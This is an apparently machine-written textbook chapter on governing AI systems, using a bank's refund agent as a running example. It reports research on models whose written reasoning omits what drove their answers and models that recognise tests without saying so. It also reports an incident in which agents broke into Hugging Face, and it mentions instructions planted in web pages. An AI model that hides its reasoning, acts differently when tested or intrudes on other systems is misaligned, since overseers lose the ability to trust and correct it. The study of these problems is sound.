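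One advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Other campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. The 70% therefore includes both serious deception and harmless cost-cutting. It might also be too low, because researchers can count only the videos they recognise as AI-generated, and convincing fakes without labels are the hardest to recognise.

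Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the missing disclosures on a patchwork of state laws. Goldin (2026) reported in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that having a law isn't enough to ensure disclosure. A campaign that wants to mislead voters has little reason to label its video, so labels mostly inform people about publishers willing to follow the rules.

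Labelling only some content can also make the rest more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people news headlines and attached warnings to only some of the false ones. People rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than a comparison group did, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them. The effect may not be equally strong for AI labels on video, but with seven videos in ten unlabelled, even a small effect would matter.

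### How people react to a notice

Notices change what people do, though not always for the better. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received a sales call from either a person or a chatbot. Chatbots that didn't say they were chatbots sold as well as the company's proficient staff. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers considered the same chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it disclosed what it was.

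The experiment shows that a company can lose a lot of money by being honest, which is a good reason to require the notice by law. It doesn't show that the notice made customers' decisions worse, since they may have been right to be wary of a sales call.

Labels on content are similarly indiscriminate. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was a third as large as labelling a headline "false". Many people seemed to take the label to mean that no human had been involved.

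A customer of the bank who reads "you are talking to an AI system" likewise does not learn which answers to doubt. A more useful notice would add that the agent can misstate the refund policy, link to the policy, and offer a way to reach an employee.

### Documentation for deployers and regulators

Deployers need more detail than customers do. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Each system must come with instructions that cover, among other things:

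- its intended purpose, and how accurate and robust it proved in testing;
- known circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups of people;
- changes that the provider has planned in advance;
- the human oversight it needs, and how to collect and interpret its logs.

Like the other high-risk requirements, these duties don't apply yet and probably won't cover the refund agent. Separate rules already require developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that build on those models, such as the bank.

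A system with high overall accuracy can still do badly on some types of case. Suppose a supplier reports that its system decides 98% of refund claims correctly. If hotel bookings make up 5% of the claims, the system could be right on 80% of those and 99% of the rest. A bank with many travel customers would then get far more errors than it expected from the documentation, so it should ask for results by type of claim as well as by customer group.

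Medical-device makers have long had to supply this kind of information. EU law requires their instructions to state a device's intended purpose, its performance, the remaining risks and when not to use it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires labelling with adequate directions for use. In draft guidance of January 2025, it recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices also describe the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations, possibly in a short summary called a model card.

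Public information about how such devices were tested has often been limited. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. The makers of 126 devices had tested them only on previously collected data, and 93 summaries reported no test at more than one site. Hospitals could not have learned from those 93 summaries how the devices performed on patients elsewhere.

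Documentation reduces failures only if someone acts on it, so it works best when it triggers a task. For example, when the developer announces a new model version, the release notes should list which abilities changed, and the bank's staff should rerun the nightly test claims before switching to it.

### Explaining the refund score

The bank can explain a refusal exactly when a simple formula produced it. Its scoring rule is

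score = 0.5 × earlier refunds − 0.2 × years as a customer,

and the bank refuses any claim that scores above 1.0. A customer with four earlier refunds and three years at the bank scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the bank refuses the claim.

Feature attribution divides a score among the facts that went into it. It measures how far each fact moved the score from a starting point, so the division depends on the starting point. The table below shows explanations of the same refusal from three starting points.

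| Comparison | Effect of earlier refunds | Effect of years as a customer | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer with no refunds (score 0) | +2.0 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| Average customer, say one refund and six years (score −0.7) | +1.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Customer who just passes, with three refunds and two and a half years (score 1.0) | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Three years at the bank counts in the customer's favour in the first and third rows and against them in the second. All three rows are arithmetically correct, so a bank that wanted to play down the role of account age could choose the comparison that suited it. An explanation should therefore state what it compares the customer with.

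Attribution is harder when facts interact. Suppose the formula added another 0.4 for customers who had both more refunds and fewer years than average. If we start from the average customer and change the refunds first, they add 1.5 and the years then add 1.0. If we change the years first, they add 0.6 and the refunds then add 1.9. Shapley values, a common solution borrowed from game theory, average each fact's contribution over every possible order, which gives 1.7 for refunds and 0.8 for years. With 30 facts there are far too many orders to try, so software estimates the average from a sample.

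A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have reversed the decision. With three earlier refunds, the same customer would have scored 0.9 and the bank would have paid. With five years at the bank and four refunds, the score would have been exactly 1.0, which also passes.

The customer can't undo a past refund, so neither counterfactual is much use as advice. They are more useful for finding mistakes. A customer who knows they have had only three refunds can point out that the bank counted one twice, and that correction alone would reverse the refusal. A customer told only "Your claim did not meet our criteria" would have nothing to check.

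Explanations can also help fraudsters. Anyone who worked out the formula would know that a new account can collect three refunds before the bank refuses a fourth. The bank could give refused customers the facts it used and the most relevant counterfactual without publishing the weights, and rely on its spending limits to limit losses to anyone who still works out the formula.

Explaining a rule correctly also doesn't make it fair. The bank could accurately explain every refusal and still refuse too many valid claims from recent immigrants.

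### Legal rights to reasons

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, its notice, called an adverse-action notice, must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

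The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to pick the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Both methods are feature attributions, but they compare the applicant with different groups. If the bank's formula decided loans, the first method would give only the number of refunds as a reason, while the second would add the short time as a customer.

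The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these notices, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to a complex algorithm. The bureau has since cut back on guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in a single notice in May 2025, so a lender shouldn't base its process on a circular. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, which don't exempt AI.

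Under American law, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the condition is set by statute.

The EU AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Steptoe, in *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, says the right doesn't cover safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. The right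 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

If the bank refused someone a loan based on an AI score, the applicant could probably invoke the right to an explanation in Article 86. A customer refused a €40 refund couldn't, because the refund agent isn't high-risk. The right probably has little practical force until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let consumers challenge a decision effectively. This standard is demanding but sensible, since the refused customer could use "you had four refunds in three years" in an appeal, while a ten-page description of the software would be no help.

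The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, may be more useful to customers for now. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers long disputed whether this included reasons for an individual result. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, thought it did. The court largely settled the matter in February 2025, in a case that began when a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula alone wouldn't be enough, but a counterfactual could be, meaning a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. It is doubtful that refusing a €40 refund is significant enough to trigger this right.

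### A language model's stated reasons

If the bank asks the agent to explain a refusal, the agent may give a fluent but false reason. It could tell the customer that the purchase was too old, although the scoring rule doesn't use the purchase's age. Software should therefore fill in the reason from the rule's inputs, and the agent should at most put it into friendlier words.

No such formula exists when the language model itself makes the decision. A model's written reasoning can help monitors spot signs of trouble, but it explains a decision only if it names what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%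 of the time.

Both models are now old, but the problem doesn't seem to have gone away in newer ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an Anthropic account published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can do more of its reasoning internally can leave more of it out of the reasons it writes down.

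Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's team long had the main goal of fully describing a model's mechanisms, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

Translating internal activity into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude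 Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

A description can allow good reconstruction and still be false, because the training rewards only the match between the numbers, not readability or honesty. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such tools, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. They are even less ready to explain a refusal to a customer. They also require access to a model's internal numbers, which a bank that rents a model doesn't have.

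The bank can still test a stated reason from outside. Suppose the agent refuses a claim and writes that the customer sent no photo of the damaged goods. Staff could add a photo and run the claim 20 times with the payment tool disconnected. If the agent still refused it 18 times, the missing photo was at most a small part of the reason. Staff could also run the original claim 20 times to see how much the decision varies by chance.

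### Do explanations improve decisions?

Explanations are also supposed to help staff catch the system's mistakes. The experimental results are mixed, and several are discouraging.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula much like the bank's. Some participants saw how the formula worked, and others saw only its output. Across experiments with 3,800 participants in total, those who saw a short formula could predict its output better. But they didn't follow it more closely when that would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers attribute this to information overload. The result suggests that showing employees the refund formula could make them worse at catching its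 mistakes.

Doctors did no better at recognising a biased model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw some cases without AI input, some with an AI diagnosis, and some with a diagnosis and a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that influenced it. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models.

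| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard AI with explanation | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased AI | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased AI with explanation | 9.1 points lower |

The heat maps should have exposed the bias, but they recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased AI also harmed performance more than the standard AI improved it. The study used written cases rather than real patients, and heat maps are only one kind of explanation.

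In some studies, explanations increased over-trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission test questions with AI help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

An explanation seems to help when it makes checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with AI help. In difficult mazes, an explanation that highlighted the route reduced over-trust, because people could follow the line and see whether it crossed a wall. Similarly, an employee at the bank can check "charged twice on 3 May" in seconds if the two card entries are on the screen, but can't check "high confidence of a valid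 claim" this way.

When people see an AI's suggestion also affects how much they trust it. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These requirements reduced over-trust more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. A bank that chose its approval screen by staff preference could easily pick one that does less to prevent over-trust.

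For refunds above €200, the employee could see the claim and the card record and make a decision before the screen shows the agent's recommendation and reasons. If the decision and the recommendation differed, the employee would look at the claim again. The bank plants false claims in the queue, so it could test this design by comparing the share of them that employees catch with the new screen and with the old one.

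## Setting up governance processes

Suppose the developer of the bank's model releases a new version and will withdraw the old one in 60 days. Somebody at the bank has to decide whether the refund agent should switch to the new one. Governance processes set out in advance who makes that decision, who can block it, and what records they must keep.

### One model change from start to finish

At the bank, the new version goes through seven steps. A smaller organisation could combine several of them.

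| Step | Who can refuse | Record | Main failure modes it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and named owner | The owner, here the head of refunds | Entry with the version, tools, data, supplier and next review date | Spread between systems |
| Risk assessment | Risk staff | List of what the change could affect and which tests it needs | Planted instructions; exceeding authority |
| Independent validation | The validator | Test report, including failed tests | Wrong output; unfair decisions |
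| Release decision | The operations director | Signed decision with any conditions | Decline after a change |
| Staged rollout | The employee on duty | Daily error counts against preset limits | Decline after a change |
| Periodic review | The board's risk committee | Comparison with the version first approved | Unfair decisions; over-trust |
| Retirement | The owner, until a fallback works | Confirmation that old keys and scheduled jobs no longer work | Exceeding authority |

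The inventory lists every AI system the bank runs, so it might show that the complaint-summary tool and the refund agent use the same model. Switching models would change both at once, and staff who use the summaries to check the agent could miss an error that both make.

The risk assessment determines how much work the later steps need. A reworded greeting needs almost none. But if the new version can open web pages and the old one couldn't, attackers can plant instructions in those pages, and risk staff could refuse the change until engineers turn that ability off.

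The operations director may want the new version live before the holiday season. If the director can overrule the validator, the bank should require written reasons and send them to the board. During the rollout, the employee on duty should be able to return to the old version without anyone's approval, just as an automatic stop needs no approval.

Periodic review catches changes that are harmless one at a time but add up. Suppose the bank makes 12 small changes in a year, and each raises the share of wrong decisions by 0.1 percentage points. In a test of 3,000 claims, each change adds three mistakes, too few to distinguish from chance. By the end of the year, the share of wrong decisions has risen from 1% to 2.2%. Reviewers would find this only by comparing the current version with the one the bank first approved.

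Retiring an old system is easy to skip once its replacement works. Knight Capital's losses began with code that the company had stopped using nine years earlier but never removed. In the bank's case, the supplier also sets the retirement date. Two weeks of testing and 12 days of staged rollout would leave the bank 34 days to fix problems or find another model.

### Model risk management in American banks

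American banks have governed statistical models in roughly this way since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. It covered models such as those that predict which borrowers will default. Regulators saw two sources of risk, errors in a model and misuse of a sound one.

The main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who could find a model's flaws, had an incentive to look for them, and had enough influence to get them fixed. Validation had three parts. For the bank's scoring rule, a validator would ask why account age should matter (conceptual soundness), check whether the mix of customers had changed (ongoing monitoring), and compare past refusals with what later turned out to be true (outcomes analysis). Banks were to review each model at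 least once a year.

On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but sets no yearly minimum, leaving the timing to each bank. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank that doesn't follow the guidance won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

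The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would not cover the bank's refund agent even if the bank were American. The agencies promised a request for information on how banks use these kinds of AI. The scoring rule might also fall outside the guidance, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. The rule would count as a model if analysts had estimated its weights from past claims, but probably not if a manager had picked them.

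Banks had wanted clearer rules. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, complained that agencies interpreted the old guidance inconsistently. Banks now have less guidance on agents than before, and American Banker concludes that they must sort out many of the questions themselves.

The principles still transfer well, and two of them suit the refund agent. A bank should validate a supplier's model even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret, and should keep comparing the model's output with real outcomes. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. For the refund agent, this could mean lowering the refund amount above which approval is required.

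### Separating operations, risk and audit

Effective challenge is hard for people who benefit from a system's approval. Suppose the head of refunds earns a bonus for closing claims quickly, and a new version of the AI system closes them 10% faster. A validator who reports to the head of refunds has good reason to be lenient.

Large companies often divide the work among three groups, which auditors call the "three lines". Operating staff run the AI agent and are responsible for its risks. Risk staff, who report to a different executive, set limits, validate changes and can refuse them. Internal auditors report to the board and check whether the other two groups do their jobs. Under SR 26-2, auditors generally don't repeat the validation. They would ask whether the validator had enough time, whether anyone acted on the failed tests, and who overruled whom.

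Separating risk staff from the people who run an agent has drawbacks. Risk staff know the agent less well, and each group may assume that another has checked it. The Federal Reserve's guidance reasonably puts more weight on the rigour of a review than on reporting lines, but rigour is harder for a board to see. A museum with a simple chatbot could ask someone from another department to spend an afternoon trying to make it fail.

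### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but makers of AI software may want to improve it several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a set of future changes when it approves the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

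A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). For example, a company whose software finds nodules in lung scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the retrained version only if it finds at least as many nodules as the current version in a fixed set of test scans. If it passes, the company can release it without a new application. The FDA's guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

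The three parts don't transfer equally well, because a device maker plans its own changes, while the bank receives changes its supplier chose.

| Part of the plan | How well it fits a model that the supplier updates |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Poorly. The bank can list only the kinds of change it will accept, such as a new version with the same tools |
| Method and pass marks | Well. The bank can run the same tests whatever the supplier has changed |
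| Impact assessment | Partly. The bank can estimate effects on customers and staff, but not what else has changed inside the model |

The bank should set its pass marks before it sees any results. Suppose it expands its nightly set of past claims to 3,000, and the old version gets 1% of them wrong, or 30. If the bank accepts new versions that make at most 37 mistakes, an equally accurate version would pass about 91% of the time, and one with twice the error rate would pass about 0.1% of the time. A version with a true error rate of 1.5% would still pass about 13% of the time, which is one reason to follow the test with a staged rollout. Checking the claims by hand at five minutes each would take one employee about 31 working days, so the bank has to build the test set well before it needs it.

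A version that discloses another customer's data should fail, whatever the total. Changes outside the plan, such as letting the agent handle loan complaints, should go back to a full risk assessment.

None of this works if the supplier can replace the model without notice, so the contract has to require the supplier to keep earlier versions available long enough for these tests.

### How AI developers decide on releases

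The bank's decision comes after the developer's. The companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which link a release to tests for dangerous abilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of them, OpenAI must put sufficient safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a decision, the company's leaders make it, and a committee of the board can reverse it. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board.

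These arrangements resemble a bank's, with thresholds, a review group and a written record. But the leaders who decide are also responsible for revenue and launch dates. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 members of Congress recount reporting by The New York Times. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the reporting, the answer they got was that testing had to be quick to avoid delaying the launch.

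Outside reviewers can improve the written case for a release. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic supplied a revised version during the review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, concluding that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. That doesn't mean the risk was high, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the text. Both reviews changed a document, but METR had no power to stop a release.

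### Independent assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and has since taken on embedded evaluation work, so it has a stake in this conclusion, but the incident's timing supports its argument.

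In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six METR researchers, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

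OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or controls. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which lets readers judge how much to trust a favourable report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

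On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised ongoing, employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but this is too generous because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies (which METR itself disclosed), and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR's freedom to publish still has some value, because a company that expelled its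 assessors after a critical report would attract attention.

Funding may matter as much as access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for paying evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. A field experiment in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) shows why the source of the money matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had part of their work rechecked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI companies could similarly pay into a common fund that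 chooses the evaluators.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside assessors depend on what employees tell them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI said that it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. According to Constantin, the company reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found they had set messages to disappear in chats with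 Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside safety organisation Redwood Research.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says "talking to METR was my job". *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives their side in more detail. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

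The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to protect its secrets, particularly when it invites outsiders in. Disappearing messages make it harder to check what someone shared, but they don't prove that anyone shared a secret. The messages and the policies in force at the time could settle much of the dispute, but OpenAI hasn't said which rule each person broke.

The firings can discourage dissent even if they were justified. Employees who don't know exactly what was forbidden will probably avoid anything close to it, and may stop answering assessors' questions candidly. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help both sides.

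The law protects only some of these conversations. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. EU law would give the bank's employees broader protection. If the bank dismissed someone who had properly reported a breach of consumer protection rules, it would have to prove it had other good grounds. The bank could go further by listing whom staff may talk to about the agent, giving written reasons for any dismissal, and requiring a board member outside the management chain to approve the dismissal of anyone who has raised a safety concern.

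### Does governance change outcomes?

Critics object that these processes mostly produce paperwork, and some cases support them. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 was published, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model to estimate possible losses on a portfolio of credit derivatives. The bank's model reviewers had approved it. The model relied on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made price swings look about half as large as they were. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the portfolio that year, though not only because of the model. The bank's own investigation found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure and overlooked flaws.

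Requiring approval from outside the team may also slow changes without making them safer. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports that, in surveys of software professionals, teams that needed approval from an outside manager or committee released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, but their changes failed just as often. This is only a correlation, and companies with fragile systems may impose more approvals. It still counts against sending every small change to a committee.

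Surgical checklists have been tested more directly. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced one in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, most of which had adopted checklists as the province began requiring hospitals to report their use. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reported compliance was very high, but some staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The first study, which had no comparison group, may also have overstated the benefit.

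There is little comparable evidence for AI governance. The Gujarat experiment, the most encouraging of these studies, changed auditors' incentives rather than adding forms. So the bank should put most of its effort into giving validators independence, time and the power to refuse, and let routine changes through if they pass automated tests, with no further review.

The bank can also test its review process. Once or twice a year, an auditor could submit a version of the agent with a hidden defect, such as refunding the list price to customers who paid less, and block its release in the payment system. If the validator approves this version, the bank learns that its review can miss serious faults even when the file looks complete.

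## Mapping safeguards to failure modes and to established controls

The bank now has more than a dozen safeguards for its refund agent. An auditor will want to know which failure each one addresses and how the bank can tell that it works. The bank can record this in a table, but only if it first describes each safeguard precisely enough for someone to check it.

### Turning a requirement into a control

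Nobody can test a requirement such as "payments must be properly authorised" until someone specifies which payments need authorisation and who can give it. Koch proposes rewriting each requirement as a control with seven parts. The table below does this for Koch's purchasing agent, which needs human approval for purchases above €5,000, and for the bank's refund agent. Koch specifies the purchasing agent's threshold and evidence, and the other entries are plausible examples.

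| Part | Purchasing agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The agent | The agent or any of its sub-agents |
| Action | Send a purchase order | Send a refund |
| What it affects | The company's money | The bank's money |
| Condition | The order is above €5,000 | Refunds on one purchase total more than €200 |
| Decision | Hold until a person approves | Hold until an employee approves |
| Evidence | Approval token, requester's identity, time, unalterable log | Approver's name, time, how long the card record was on screen |
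| Owner | Head of purchasing | Head of refunds |

The condition is the easiest part to get wrong. The purchasing agent's condition, as written, would let the agent avoid approval for a €6,000 purchase by placing two orders of €3,000. The bank's condition prevents this kind of splitting by adding up the refunds on each purchase.

Koch then uses six criteria to judge whether software can enforce a control while the agent is running. Here is how they apply to two of the bank's requirements.

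| Criterion | "An employee approves large refunds" | "Refusals are fair to every group" |
|---|---|---|
| When must someone prevent the harm? | Before the payment leaves | The harm shows up later, across many cases |
| Can software see what it needs in advance? | Yes, the amount | No, it needs a comparison between groups |
| Is there a clear rule? | Yes, €200 | No |
| How much human judgement does it take? | Little | A lot |
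| Is a mistake hard to undo? | Often | Less so, since the bank can reopen a claim |
| Is the evidence clear? | Yes, the approval log | Often disputed |

Koch gives no scores or weights, but adds that the interruption has to be tolerable. Requiring approval for every refund would do well on the six criteria but take too much staff time to be tolerable.

Koch considers three of the purchasing agent's five requirements good candidates for runtime enforcement: approved vendors, the €5,000 limit and restricted access to other systems. The fourth, that someone can trace and replay every action, needs logging at runtime and review afterwards. The fifth, that the supplier ranking should be fair, explainable and open to challenge, is a poor candidate. Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

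Translating a requirement like fairness into a rule that software can check may narrow its meaning. One such rule is "the agent must refuse the same share of claims from new and old accounts". Suppose the agent refuses 10% of claims from each group, but half of the refused claims from new accounts were valid, compared with a tenth of those from old accounts. The agent follows the rule but wrongly refuses 5% of claims from new accounts and 1% from old ones. Koch recommends checking every translated control for this kind of narrowing.

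### The relations a crosswalk can record

A crosswalk matches items in one set of controls or requirements to items in another. Many crosswalks link two items without explaining how they are related, so the reader still has to study both texts. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) use "crosswalk" only for these bare links and define five relations, borrowed from set theory, for more informative tables.

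The table below applies the five relations to the bank's rule that an employee must approve any refund above €200.

| The bank's rule is... | The other rule | Does following the bank's rule satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Staff must authorise refunds of more than €200 | Yes |
| A superset | An employee must approve any refund above €500 | Yes |
| A subset | An employee must approve any refund above €100 | No, refunds from €100 to €200 are missing |
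| Overlapping | An employee must approve any payment above €1,000, including those to suppliers | Only for refunds |
| Unrelated | The bank must keep logs for six months | No |

The relation between two rules also depends on whether one compares their wording, their meaning or the results of following them. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two NIST frameworks with nearly identical requirements on managing identities, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The requirements overlap in wording, but are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. A bank should compare results where it can, because two rules that both require "human approval" can lead to very different amounts of checking.

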